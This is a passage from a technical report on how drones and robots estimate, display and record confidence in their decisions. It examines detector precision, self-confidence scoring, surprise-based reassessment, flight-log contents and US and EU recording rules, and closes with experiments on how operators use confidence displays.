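According to the study's summary, up to 74% of uncertain decisions led to unsafe states, and Superialist detected uncertainty with up to 96% precision and gave up to 50 seconds' warning. Each figure is the better result from two tests. The percentages come from the earlier layouts and the 50 seconds from the varied ones. On the varied layouts, 17 of the 30 alarms were on safe flights, and 12 of the 25 unsafe flights set off no alarm.

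The 50 seconds is an average, despite the "up to". In one published example, the first alarm came about 210 seconds before the drone entered an unsafe area, and in another, about 40 seconds before a crash. A pilot who has to take over also needs to know the shortest warning times, which an average doesn't show.

The percentages are based on 731 labelled flights, far fewer than the 5,000 simulated, and those 731 are repeated runs of only 74 layouts. Khatiri and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 67% to 80% for the 74% figure, but the real uncertainty is probably larger because runs of the same layout tend to end in similar ways.

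The test layouts were also unusually dangerous, so the 74% precision may not carry over to routine flying. If only 1% of ordinary flights were unsafe and Superialist kept its error rates from the earlier layouts, then in 1,000 flights it would raise alarms on about 9 of the 10 unsafe flights and about 103 of the 990 safe ones. Only about 8% of its alarms would be on unsafe flights, though the false alarm rate would probably be lower in open air.

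All the flights followed the same three-waypoint mission, without wind or moving obstacles. Wind could make a drone's heading change more often, and the study does not show how many false alarms that would cause. Khatiri and colleagues suggest adding information from inside the planner and from the sensors, though a detector built that way would work only with the system it was designed for.

### Estimating success by simulating the mission

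An operator who wants to know whether a mission will succeed needs a prediction of its outcome. *Factorized machine self-confidence* (FaMSeC) is a framework for producing one, together with checks on how far to trust it. Israelsen and colleagues divide it into five factors:

- outcome assessment, or whether the plan is likely to produce an acceptable result;
- solver quality, or whether the planner finds good enough plans for this task;
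- model validity, or how well the software's model matches the real world;
- alignment with user intent, or whether the software has understood the goal;
- past experience, or how similar tasks turned out.

They give detailed methods for outcome assessment and solver quality but only outline possible approaches to the other three. Checking model validity against experience, for example, requires records of past missions, which a drone doesn't have when it first flies in a new area.

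The factors matter because the same poor outcome score can have different causes. Israelsen and colleagues simulated a delivery vehicle that had to reach its goal without being caught by a pursuer. On a road network with no way past the pursuer, the score was very low even with the best possible plan. The score also fell to its minimum on a network with several escape routes when the planner had not finished calculating. More computing time would help only on the second network. The solver quality factor can show whether more time would help by comparing the planner's simulated results with those expected from a more thorough planner.

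#### The calculation

Conlon and colleagues applied a version called *generalized outcome assessment* to their simulated surveillance drone, a fixed-wing aircraft with a wingspan of 2.6 metres. The drone had 60 seconds to visit as many of six targets as it could. Its planner uses a model called a world model, which the researchers trained on 40,000 one-minute simulated flights with random control inputs.

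The assessment has five steps:

1. The software simulates the mission many times, in this study 25.
2. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, for example from zero to six targets visited.
3. The operator chooses the lowest acceptable outcome, z*.
4. The software compares the simulated outcomes with z* and calculates a score from −1 to 1.
5. It converts the score into a label such as "good" or "very bad".

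The comparison uses two sums, in which P(z) is the share of simulated missions that end with outcome z:

upper = sum over all z ≥ z* of (z − z* + 1) × P(z)

lower = sum over all z < z* of (z* − z) × P(z)

score = (upper − lower) / (upper + lower)

In wind, the drone visited 2.5 targets on average, with a standard deviation of 1. In an invented set of 25 missions that fits those figures, one mission visits no targets, three visit one, eight visit two, nine visit three and four visit four. If the operator wants at least three targets, the upper sum is (9 × 1 + 4 × 2) / 25 = 0.68. The lower sum is (1 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 8 × 1) / 25, which is also 0.68, so the score is 0.

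| Targets required | Missions that meet the requirement | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 96% | 0.97 | Very good |
| 2 or more | 84% | 0.77 | Very good |
| 3 or more | 52% | 0.00 | Fair |
| 4 or more | 16% | −0.81 | Very bad |

#### Reading the score and its label

The score depends on how far each outcome lies above or below the requirement, as well as how likely it is, so it is not a probability of success. In an example by Israelsen and colleagues, which uses rewards instead of ranked outcomes, a plan is equally likely to gain 25 or lose 5. Its score is 0.67, although it succeeds half the time.

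The score can also hide the risk of a rare disaster. With the same reward-based version, a plan that gains 1 in 99% of cases and loses 33 in the other 1% scores 0.5, and so does a plan that gains 1 in 75% of cases and loses 1 in the other 25%. An operator might accept one of these risks and refuse the other, but would have to see the simulated outcomes to tell them apart.

The meaning of each label depends on where the designers set the cutoffs. In the 2025 drone study, any score above 0.5 is "very good". If a mission can only succeed or fail, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a 75% success rate, so "very good" can describe a mission that fails almost one time in four. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) sets the cutoff for "very good" at 0.75, which corresponds to an 87.5% success rate, so a score of 0.6 would only be "good" on its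 scale.

#### The surveillance drone in wind

Conlon and colleagues simulated 25 missions in calm air and 25 in a steady wind of about 7 metres a second. The table gives averages, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Outcome | Calm | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Battery left at the end | 52% (23) | 27% (23) |
| Time to first target | 17 s (4) | 16 s (8) |
| Targets visited | 3 (0) | 2.5 (1) |

If an operator asked for at least 40% of the battery to remain, confidence would be "very good" in calm air and "very bad" in wind. For three or more targets, it would be "very good" in calm air and an even chance in wind.

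In both conditions, the drone would report the same "very good" confidence of reaching its first target within 20 seconds. But in wind the times varied much more, and the drone sometimes reached that target only near the end of the minute.

Twenty-five simulations are also too few to rule out uncommon failures. Even if all 25 meet the requirement, the failure rate within the simulation could be as high as about 11%, at the 95% confidence level.

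### When the model of the world is wrong

The wind results also show how a wrong assumption can distort a self-assessment. Suppose the forecast is for calm but the drone meets the 7-metre wind. The software simulates calm missions and reports a score of 1.0 for visiting three targets, when the drone actually has an even chance of doing so. Running more simulations wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they would all leave out the wind.

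Conlon and colleagues calculated the scores from outcomes produced in the Gazebo simulator and did not report a comparison with separately flown missions. Their results show that the score responds to wind, but not how often a real drone with a given score would succeed.

A drone can check its model for errors during flight by comparing what it observes with what the model predicted. One measure is the *surprise index*, the sum of the probabilities of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. Suppose a model predicts a 0.60 probability that a robot will see no craters ahead, 0.30 that it will see one, 0.08 two and 0.02 three. If the robot sees one crater, the index is 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10. If it sees two, the index is 0.02. A low index suggests that the model does not fit the conditions.

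*Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making* (2023) compares this measure with the consistency tests that engineers use on navigation filters. According to the paper, an extreme but possible event is hard to distinguish from one that the model cannot explain.

*Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) tested whether a robot can use surprise to keep its self-assessment up to date. A simulated ground robot had to deliver cargo to one of three places while avoiding craters and dust, and chose the place with the highest assessed confidence. In some runs, the researchers moved the obstacles after ten steps without updating the robot's map. One version of the robot assessed its chances only at the start, and another repeated the assessment whenever the surprise index fell below 0.05.

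Across 100 attempts in each condition, the two versions did equally well when the map stayed correct, but the version that reassessed made significantly more deliveries when the obstacles moved. In another experiment, with a single destination, its confidence changed when obstacles appeared or disappeared during the journey.

The test covered only one kind of error, however. The robot's map became outdated, but its model of how it moved was an exact copy of the simulator's. If ice on a drone's wing changed how the aircraft flew, the drone might register a surprise and then repeat the simulation with the same wrong model of flight. A cable the camera misses doesn't produce a surprising observation. A model that predicts a very wide range of outcomes will also seldom give a low index, even if its predictions are of little use.

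Reassessment also takes time. Conlon and colleagues needed about 47 seconds on a laptop to simulate 25 missions of only 60 seconds each. A ground robot can stop while it waits for the result, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving to stay in the air.

### A chance of winning on a pilot's display

A mission estimate can also come from software outside the system that flies the aircraft. *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy* (Taylor, 2022) describes a display for pilots whose aircraft fights a close-range air battle autonomously. The pilot has other tasks but can take over at any time. In a virtual-reality cockpit, the display showed "W30: 75" for a 75% chance of winning within the next 30 seconds. A separate assessor was to supply the estimate, based on the autonomy's past results in similar situations.

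The win estimate was difficult to compute in this early work. Taylor concluded that it had to be reliable to be useful and would probably need to combine the system's self-assessment with the outside one. The pilots found a simpler indicator of whether the aircraft was in an offensive, neutral or defensive position useful, though some wanted to see it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. Taylor does not report how many pilots took part. He also does not report how often the win estimates were right, so it is unclear whether "75" meant a 75% chance.

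Even if it did, the remaining 25% would include both defeats and fights still undecided after 30 seconds. So "75" does not mean that the pilot has a 25% chance of being shot down.

The display also depended on the company that supplied the autonomy, because different systems did not produce equivalent data. The systems often revised their assessments several times a second, and Taylor advises slowing the display to a speed that people can follow. A slowed display lags when the situation changes suddenly. If the estimate drops from 75 to 25 and the display shows an average of the last five seconds, the pilot still sees 65 a second later.

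### Drones directed by language models

A language model or vision-language model can act as a planner, turning an instruction such as "search the roof" into a series of steps. It can produce two numbers that look like measures of confidence.

A *token probability* is the probability the model assigns to the next piece of text. It depends on wording as well as on the plan. If a model gives "land" a probability of 0.50 and "descend" 0.45, neither looks certain, although both may lead to the same manoeuvre. A plan's combined probability also depends on its length. A plan of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each has a combined probability of 0.36, and a longer plan with the same probability per token would have a lower one even if it were safer.

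A *stated confidence* is a number that a language model writes when someone asks how likely the plan is to work. The model produces it in the same way as the rest of its text, so "90% confident" might not be based on any simulation or record of past flights. A developer needs to check the number's calibration, as with a detector's scores, before presenting it as a chance of success.

A success count is easier to interpret. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) gives people success counts for robots controlled by large pretrained models. In one example, a robot has to put a drink can in a basket. The robot's estimate is 3 successes in 5 attempts, with dropping the can beside the basket listed as a likely failure. Separately, the information box shows that the robot succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts at a similar task, moving an aubergine from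 a sink to a pot.

Small counts leave a lot of uncertainty. If the 3 out of 5 came from independent trials, the 95% range for the true success rate would run from about 23% to 88%. For 7 out of 10, it would run from about 40% to 89%. That record would also apply to the can only if the two tasks were equally difficult. A drone operator who has a record of ten roof searches in good weather and is about to send the drone out in rain faces both problems.

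## What current drones show and record, and what the rules require

Operators can use a success rate or a detection score only if it appears on the screen, and investigators can use it only if it is still available after the flight. A drone may show a coloured warning without recording the number behind it, or log thousands of values that nobody reads until something goes wrong.

### What the pilot sees and what the drone keeps

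Position figures are the easiest to interpret, because some makers document their units. The position message in Olympe, a developer kit from the French drone maker Parrot, includes separate errors for latitude, longitude and altitude. Parrot defines each as one standard deviation in metres and uses −1 when no value is available. An app that treated −1 as a very small error would show high confidence when the value was missing.

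DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, grades the satellite signal from 0 to 5 in version 4 of its Mobile SDK, an older kit for writing apps that control its drones. DJI explains some levels by what the drone can do, such as hover in place or record a home point. But the level describes only the signal, and a strong signal that has bounced off a building can still give a wrong position.

The DJI kit also reports how well the drone is following an object the user has selected. The possible states include tracking with low confidence and tracking with high confidence. DJI gives no figure for the boundary between them, so an operator can't tell whether "high" means the drone keeps track of its target 99% of the time or 70%.

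The table gives examples and does not cover Skydio or most delivery companies. "Not documented" means the developer kit or article describing the quantity does not address the point. The maker may still store the value or explain it elsewhere.

| Quantity | Shown live | Stored | Documented meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PX4 position accuracy | Number sent to the ground station | Yes | One standard deviation, in metres |
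| ArduPilot filter "variances" | Numbers, with a warning above the threshold | Yes | Innovation relative to its limit |
| Parrot location error | Number sent to the app | Not documented | One standard deviation, in metres |
| DJI satellite signal | Icon | Yes, in the app's flight record | Levels from 0 to 5 |
| DJI tracking confidence | "Low" or "high", sent to the app | Not documented | Not documented beyond the two names |
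| Amazon MK30 detection scores | Not documented; Axios describes a map and no live video | Not documented | Not documented |

### The confidence field in video metadata

Many military and surveillance drones send data about their detections along with the video. The Motion Imagery Standards Board (MISB), a US defence body, publishes a standard format for this data, ST 0903. It covers video moving target indication, in which software marks moving objects in the picture.

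*Supported MISB 903 (VMTI) tags*, a list from the video software company ImpleoTV, includes a field called Target Confidence Level. Other fields hold the target's priority, colour, intensity and position, and the corners of its bounding box.

ImpleoTV's *MISB 0903 Converter Library Version 2.0.7* creates one set of data for each video frame, with a separate pack for every target. It can attach this set to the drone's other video metadata or send it as a separate stream. If the set is sent separately, anyone who saves only the video loses the confidence scores.

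Scores from different systems may not be comparable even if they are all stored under "confidence". For the same vehicle, a system calibrated to report whether an object is there might give 0.90, one whose calibration also accounts for how well the box fits might give 0.63, and a third might give an uncalibrated 0.97.

To make the scores comparable, a standard would have to define what counts as a correct detection and require suppliers to check their scores against that definition. The lists of supported fields give only a name for the confidence value. Unless a supplier explains how it calculates the scores, an operator can reasonably use them to rank targets within one system, but not to compare targets across different systems.

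The name "confidence" can also cover two different quantities. West Ridge Systems' (2022) open-source code for the format uses one data type for the confidence of both targets and trackers. A detector's confidence usually concerns whether there is an object in this frame. A tracker's may concern whether the software is still following the same object, so it can be high even when that object is a rock.

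A file can hold some of the missing context. ImpleoTV's *VMTI Field Dependencies* describes a test that checks whether each target's algorithm reference matches an algorithm definition in the same data. An investigator could use such a reference to find out which software produced a score. However, RidgeRun's *LibMISB*, a software library for the format, lists target confidence but no algorithm definition among its supported fields. Unless a developer extends the library, its output can contain a score without identifying the software that produced it.

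Two simpler fields, the total number of targets detected in the frame and the number reported, may be more useful after an accident. If they read 12 and 5, the software detected seven targets that it did not report, perhaps because they scored too low. A recording of the operator's screen would not show those seven. RidgeRun's list includes only the number reported.

### An interface with a movable threshold

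*Edge-Native, Behavior-Adaptive Drone System for Wildlife Monitoring* (Kline, Katole and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that shows a model's confidence and lets the operator move an alarm threshold. The researchers built it to help drone pilots film zebras, giraffes and wild horses without making them run.

A detector first finds the animals, and the software drops any that score 0.5 or less. A second model then labels what each remaining animal is doing. The software calculates a vigilance score, the share of the herd with their heads up. If two of five zebras have raised their heads, the score is 0.4.

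The operator sees the live video with boxes and labels, a bar for the vigilance score, and a panel with the battery level, navigation mode and model confidence. A slider sets the alarm threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. The bar is green below half the threshold, yellow from there up to the threshold, and red above it. A chime sounds when the bar turns red, and a prompt flashes if the score stays above the threshold for more than 10 seconds.

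The default threshold is 0.3. Kline and colleagues suggest about 0.5 for herds used to people and 0.2 for herds that are not. They argue that no fixed setting would suit both, and that mothers with young, the time of day and recent disturbances also matter.

The slider sets the share of the herd that must look up before the alarm sounds. It does not change the minimum confidence score for detecting an animal, so moving it to 0.1 will not restore a zebra that was excluded because the detector scored it at 0.4.

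The paper does not explain how the software calculates the model confidence shown on the panel. If four animals score 0.95 and one scores 0.55, the panel could show the average, 0.87, or the lowest score, 0.55, and the operator would need to know which.

The treatment of doubtful labels can also change the alarm. In the paper's description, an animal is left out of the calculation if its behaviour label scores below 0.5, but the published algorithm keeps that animal in the herd count and treats it as calm. Suppose one of five zebras clearly has its head up, two are clearly grazing, and the labels for the other two are doubtful. The description gives a vigilance score of 1/3, or 0.33, which sets off the red alarm at the default threshold. The algorithm gives 1/5, or 0.20, which produces a silent yellow bar.

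To avoid false alarms, the system waits until the score passes the threshold in three consecutive frames. At 30 frames a second, that takes a tenth of a second, during which the picture barely changes. On a computer without a graphics processor, the design uses only every 40th frame, so three frames span about 2.7 seconds and provide somewhat more independent evidence.

Kline and colleagues tested the method on recordings of seven missions, not with operators using the interface in the field. The animals ran in four of the missions, and each time the vigilance score had passed 0.3 between 22 and 91 seconds earlier, or 51 seconds on average. The researchers then simulated a five-second pause or retreat after each alert and projected that 82.8% of the video would be usable, compared with 71.9% under manual piloting. They acknowledge that recordings can't show whether a pause would have calmed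 the herd, and they don't report how often the method would have given false alerts.

The drone sends its video to a ground station, which displays the results. The drone's own flight log may therefore lack the scores, even if the ground station's files contain them. The paper doesn't mention a record of the slider's position. Without one, an investigator could not tell whether the alarm stayed silent because the herd was calm or because the operator had set the threshold at 0.9.

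### What decides whether a score survives the flight

Flight data come from recorders on the drone or from telemetry, the data it sends to the ground station. The *A20 Final Report* (2021) from ASSURE, a group of universities that does drone research for the FAA, found that these records vary widely in usefulness and robustness.

A flight log contains only what the drone was set to record. By default, PX4 logs from when the operator arms the motors until the operator disarms them, so the log may miss a fault that appears during preflight preparation. ArduPilot has a setting that stores the data needed to rerun the navigation filter after a flight, but it is off by default, so an investigator may have the filter's results but be unable to reproduce them.

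The logging rate also matters. If a detector processes 30 frames a second and the log samples once a second, the log keeps only one of every 30 sets of scores. If a person is in view for half a second, there is a 50% chance that the log takes no sample in that time. The software could instead record the highest score in each second and the number of frames in which it found the object.

Scores take up about a thousandth of the space that video does. At 30 frames a second, ten boxes a frame and 20 bytes a box, scores take about 22 megabytes an hour, while video at 50 megabits a second takes 22.5 gigabytes. A designer who wants to save space will probably keep the scores and drop the images.

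But without the images, nobody can check whether a box scored 0.8 contained a person or a rock, or look for people the detector missed. Recorded video is also usually compressed, while the detector may have worked on uncompressed frames, so running the same model on the recording can produce different scores from those in flight.

One compromise is to save full images from the seconds around each warning or sudden manoeuvre. This would miss a cable that the detector never found, because no warning would trigger the recording. Also saving a full image at regular intervals would give the investigator some pictures of what the detector missed.

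Encryption protects flight data but can also prevent investigators from reading it. Drone Industry Review's *Privacy Safeguards and the FAA's New Logging Rules* (2025), an article on a trade site, advises operators to encrypt their logs, limit access by job role and record every export. DJI encrypts newer flight records from its apps and publishes software that can read them, but users need a key from the company.

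A full memory card is another common limit. If the software records video in a loop at 22.5 gigabytes an hour, a 64-gigabyte card holds less than three hours before new video replaces the old. Airliners' cockpit voice recorders have had the same problem. Bloomberg Government's *Cockpit Voice Recorders Must Retain 25 Hours of Data* (2026) reports that the FAA has raised the required recording time from two hours to 25 for newly built commercial aircraft that can carry 30 or more passengers. A drone operator can avoid overwriting evidence by grounding the drone after an incident until its storage has been copied.

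A crash may destroy the most important data. Logging software often holds data in memory briefly before writing it to the card. If it writes once a second and the impact cuts the power, the log can lose up to the last second of flight, or 15 metres of travel for a drone flying at 15 metres a second. Telemetry recorded on the ground survives even if the drone burns, but trees or buildings can block the radio link during a descent, and the link may carry fewer values than the onboard log.

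ASSURE's *A55 Final Report* proposes a specific set of data for drone recorders to store and describes ordinary SD cards as workable for smaller drones. It also calls for more research into how recorders survive extreme conditions and for mechanical tests that better simulate crashes.

A surviving confidence score is hard to interpret unless the log also identifies the model that produced it. The firmware version may not be enough to identify the model if the maker can update the model separately. The investigator also needs to know whether the software had already corrected the score, because a correction can move it across a threshold, as in the anti-drone study described earlier.

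A good record would therefore identify the model, its score correction, its list of object classes and its thresholds. The software can do this with a *hash*, a short code calculated from a file. If the file changes, the code will almost certainly change too. Storing one hash per flight takes a few dozen bytes.

### What US rules require

The FAA's Part 107, which covers most small commercial drones, does not require a flight recorder. Most drones under Part 107 need an individual waiver to fly beyond the pilot's sight, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains.

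A proposed rule, Part 108, would make such flights routine, but it was not yet in force in early December 2026. The FAA published the proposal in August 2025 and reopened it for comments in January 2026. On 10 July it sent the final version to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews federal rules. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the text was not public at that point. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the review was still under way shortly before the legal deadline of 7 December.

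The proposal includes duties to report information and keep records, according to the FAA's *Beyond Visual Line of Sight (BVLOS)* (2025). Drone Industry Review lists the time, the start and destination coordinates, the aircraft, the type of operation, the crew and possibly details of the cargo. This list comes from a trade site rather than the rule, so it may not cover all of an operator's duties.

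No item on that list is a confidence score. A record containing all of them could show that a particular drone took a parcel to a particular garden at 14:05, but not whether the detector found anything on the lawn or how it scored the drop zone.

AirData, a company that stores flight logs, says in its guide *Part 108* that the proposal would also require the drone to compare its behaviour with its declared plan and alert the operator to any deviation. Such an alert could show that wind had pushed the drone off course. It would not warn of the thin cable in the earlier example, because the drone was following its plan when it hit the cable.

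Part 108 could make good flight records more important by giving people less to do during the flight. DJI's *Part 108 can unlock BVLOS. Let's make sure it works for everyone* objects that the proposal would accept only highly automated drones, although pilots fly most of today's drones by hand. Nilsson (2025) explains in *The BVLOS Rulemaking* that the proposal would also shift responsibility for safety from the individual pilot to the company. A flight coordinator could supervise several drones, but only as many as they can manage safely in both normal conditions and an emergency. If one of those drones makes a bad decision by itself, the coordinator may have little to tell an investigator.

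The final rule may not differ much from the proposal. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, said the published version was "very much what's coming", according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. He also said the department did not want to tie the rule to particular technologies. The department describes the proposal as performance-based, meaning it sets results for companies to achieve and leaves them some choice of method. That approach makes a detailed list of required software outputs less likely, though the final text could still include one.

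Under a federal regulation, 49 CFR 830.10, an operator who has to report an accident to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) must preserve the aircraft's recordings and other records until the NTSB takes or releases them. The regulation doesn't require the operator to record detection scores.

### What European rules and guidance require

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has dealt more directly with explanations and recording. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024) advises developers to record the data needed to explain a system's behaviour after a flight, including its interactions with the user. It also covers software that monitors the confidence of a model's outputs, and recommends training users how to respond to its warnings.

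EASA's 2024 concept paper is non-binding guidance, and it may not cover the most autonomous drones. EASA distinguishes three levels of AI. Level 1 software assists a person, Level 2 software works with a person as a team, and Level 3 is more advanced automation. The paper covers only Levels 1 and 2. A drone that assesses a garden, chooses a drop zone and releases a parcel by itself could well be at Level 3.

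In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, along with accepted ways of meeting them. These specifications do not bind drone makers until EASA adopts them and links them to the rules for particular types of aircraft and operation.

The EU AI Act's logging duty looks as if it should apply. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Companies that provide these systems and organisations that use them must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months.

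As adopted in 2024, however, the Act treats aviation separately. Under Article 2(2) and Annex I, most of the Act's direct duties, including the logging duty in Article 12, do not apply to AI systems that are high-risk because they are safety components of certificated aviation products, including drones. Instead, Article 108 of the Act (unrelated to the FAA's Part 108) amends the EU's main aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes certain new aviation rules. A drone maker's logging duties will therefore depend on those rules.

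The exception for aviation products does not cover every AI system a drone might carry. Some systems, such as facial recognition that identifies people from a distance, are high-risk because of their use, whatever machine they run on. If police use such a system with a drone's camera, the logging duty can apply to it even though it does not apply to the drone's obstacle detector.

Article 12 also sets minimum contents for the logs of these identification systems. The logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. The list does not include a confidence score. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

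### Proposals for a standard event recorder

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that every robot and autonomous system carry the equivalent of an airliner's flight recorder, which would continuously record its sensor data and relevant internal states. An investigator could then try to reconstruct what the machine did and why. Winfield and other colleagues followed this in 2022 with a draft open standard for social robots, which are designed to interact with people.

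A common format would save investigators from decoding a different log for every make of drone. But the example of video metadata shows that the format would need to define its fields as well as name them. Otherwise, a field for "decision confidence" could hold an action probability from one drone and a predicted success rate from another, and the two can differ widely for the same choice.

*IEEE 7001-2021*, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, defines levels of transparency for different groups, including users and accident investigators, so that a buyer can specify a level and test whether a product reaches it. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or regulation requires it. ASSURE's proposed list of data is more specific to drones, but it is only a recommendation.

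US road safety investigators have reached a similar conclusion about cars. In March 2026, the NTSB (2026) reported on two fatal crashes in 2024 involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system. In San Antonio, a Ford hit a stationary car on a motorway, killing the stationary car's driver. In Philadelphia, another Ford hit two stationary cars, and both of their drivers died. The NTSB concluded that the Ford drivers' overreliance on the system contributed to both crashes.

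No US federal rule requires partly automated driving systems to record data during a crash. The NTSB found that manufacturers often lack the information they need to comply with a federal order to report such crashes. It recommended requiring crash data recording and automatic crash notification. Notification would also help with drones, because a manufacturer that learns of a crash immediately can ask the operator to save the log before another flight overwrites it.

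The available records showed no braking or steering by the driver or the system in the moments before both BlueCruise crashes. They do not show whether the software missed the stationary vehicle, detected it with a low score, or detected it and decided not to brake. A recorder would have to store detections, scores and decisions as well as control movements to distinguish these possibilities. The NTSB did not specify in its announcement which data the recorders should store.

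## How operators use the confidence they are shown

A flight recorder can store the confidence score shown on the screen, but not how the operator interpreted it. Evidence on how people interpret these scores comes from experiments, mostly with people who were not drone operators. Operators also don't judge every score, because some systems are designed to act by themselves when confidence is high and call a person only when it is low.

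### Drones that act on their own confidence

DroneResponse, a system from the University of Notre Dame, sends several small drones on emergency missions such as river rescues. In *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems*, Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues (2021) give the example of a DroneResponse drone that is searching a river in snow and detects a possible victim with a score of 0.43. The drone could ask the operator what to do, or it could start tracking the victim because the score is above a fixed threshold, and then tell the operator. Abraham and colleagues propose a different approach, which they call adaptive autonomy: the drone checks whether its vision model is reliable in the present conditions and asks for help if it is not.

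The detection score can't show whether the model is reliable, because it comes from that same model and may itself be wrong in unfamiliar snow. The proposal therefore adds two checks. One uses dropout sampling to measure how much the results vary, and also allows for camera noise such as glare and vibration. The other uses a weather classifier to label the scene and compares it with the weather in the training pictures. If either check fails, the drone treats its vision model as unreliable and follows different rules:

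| Detection score | Vision model | What the drone does |
|---|---|---|
| At or above the detection threshold | Reliable | Starts tracking and notifies the operator |
| At or above the detection threshold | Unreliable | Sends a high-priority alert and asks permission to track |
| Between the alert and detection thresholds | Either | Sends a low-priority alert and carries on with its task |

The detection threshold in the example is 0.4, so a score of 0.43 would normally be enough for the drone to stop searching and follow the victim. Because of the snow, it first checks with the operator, who can confirm the sighting, reject it or request more images. If the operator requests more images, the drone moves and films the spot again.

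The rule for lower scores does not account for reliability. If snow lowers a real victim's score to 0.35, the operator gets only a low-priority alert. The operator's time is also limited. When several drones request help at once, the proposed system ranks their requests, and the drones that have to wait act on their own best estimate. A snowstorm could make all of them fail the check together, so the operator would have the least time for each drone when the vision models were least reliable.

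Abraham and colleagues had not yet built the whole system or tested its thresholds. They focus on decisions that leave a person time to respond. They warn that people who mostly supervise can lose track of the situation, and may then struggle to respond when the drone prompts them.

### A flying robot arm that returns control

Lee, Balachandran and colleagues (2026), in *SPIRIT*, tested a working system that adjusts its autonomy in a similar way. Its robot arm sits on a platform that hangs from a cable and steadies itself with propellers. The operator moves a second arm on the ground, which the flying arm copies, and feels forces through it. Software estimates the position of the target, such as a valve, and adds a force that guides the arm towards it:

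command = α × operator's force + (1 − α) × software's force

Here α is the operator's share of control. It is normally 0.5, but if the total variance of the software's estimate passes a limit, α becomes 1 and the guiding force stops. Suppose the operator pushes left with a force of 4 newtons while the software, which has the target in the wrong place, pushes right with 2. With α at 0.5, the arm receives a command of 1 newton to the left, and with α at 1 it receives the full 4.

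The researchers set the limit at the upper end of the variances they recorded in normal conditions. The total adds uncertainty about the target's position to uncertainty about its rotation, so an operator can't read it as a distance. A headset shows the operator this confidence value and their share of control, which they can change with a foot pedal.

Fifteen people with little or no experience of remote control used the arm to grasp a valve they could not see directly. The researchers then made the perception software fail by adding random noise to its sensor data:

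| With failed perception | SPIRIT | Comparison system |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 15 of 15 (100%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Average time | 78 s | 335 s |

The comparison system, which kept its guiding force on regardless of uncertainty, faced a different fault. A real failure might have broken the hardware, so the researchers emulated one by shaking the guiding force ten times a second with an amplitude of 10 centimetres. Lee and colleagues argue that a real failure could be worse, for example if a sudden jump in the estimate drove the arm into an obstacle. It could also be milder, such as a small steady error that an operator could push against. The 40% therefore applies to this artificial fault and doesn't predict how often people would cope with real ones.

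The test also doesn't separate the effect of the display from that of the automatic handover. SPIRIT both switched off the faulty guidance automatically and showed the operator its confidence, so participants could have succeeded without looking at the confidence value. Separating the two effects would take one version with the handover but no display, and another with the display and pedal but no automatic handover. On an eight-point scale, participants rated the headset 6.8 and the force feedback 6.3 for helping them understand the robot's confidence and authority, but these ratings don't measure whether the display changed what they did.

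A related comparison suggests that, when perception was working, the guiding force mattered more than the interface. Thirteen of the 15 participants completed the task with a plain video screen, taking 160 seconds on average. With the headset and force feedback added, 14 completed it, in an average of 149 seconds. With the guiding force as well, all 15 completed it, in an average of 62 seconds.

Returning control to the operator helps only if the operator can do the job without the software, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. An operator who supervises a delivery drone using a map and no live video could not take over a descent in this way.

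### Does showing confidence improve decisions?

McGuirl and Sarter (2006) studied pilots who used a decision aid for in-flight icing in a simulator. One group knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other saw updates on its confidence during the flight. The pilots who saw the updates had fewer stalls caused by icing. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022), a survey of research on trust in software, cites this experiment as evidence that confidence information helps people judge when to trust an aid.

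In the icing experiment, "confidence" meant how closely the current case matched the data used to train the aid. This measure is more like the reliability check proposed for DroneResponse than a detector's score. The result is therefore weak evidence for showing detection scores, but it supports warning operators about unfamiliar conditions. Cancro and colleagues similarly say that high confidence should be ignored if the input probably lies outside the training data.

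#### Simulated deliveries and robots

An experiment on machine self-confidence, the estimate of mission success described earlier, gave people a simpler choice. McGinley and Ahmed summarise it in *Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making*. In 30 simulated cases, 255 paid online participants decided whether to send a delivery truck through a road network where a bandit might catch it. They gained 1 point for a successful delivery, lost 1 for a failed one and lost 0.25 for keeping the truck at home.

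Under these rules, sending the truck has the better expected score when its chance of success is above 37.5%. At exactly 37.5%, the expected score is 0.375 − 0.625 = −0.25, the same as for not sending it. A good player should therefore often send a truck that is more likely to fail than to succeed. Some participants saw the software's assessment of the likely outcome, of the quality of its plan, or of both, and others saw neither. Seeing any of these assessments had a strong positive effect on the total score, a weaker one on reported trust and almost none on decision time. McGinley and Ahmed don't give the sizes of the effects.

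In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, 155 online participants could drive a simulated ground robot themselves or let it drive itself. Before a task, the robot might rate its confidence at one of five grades, from "very bad" to "very good". For some participants the grade came from 100 simulations of the task, and for others the software picked it at random.

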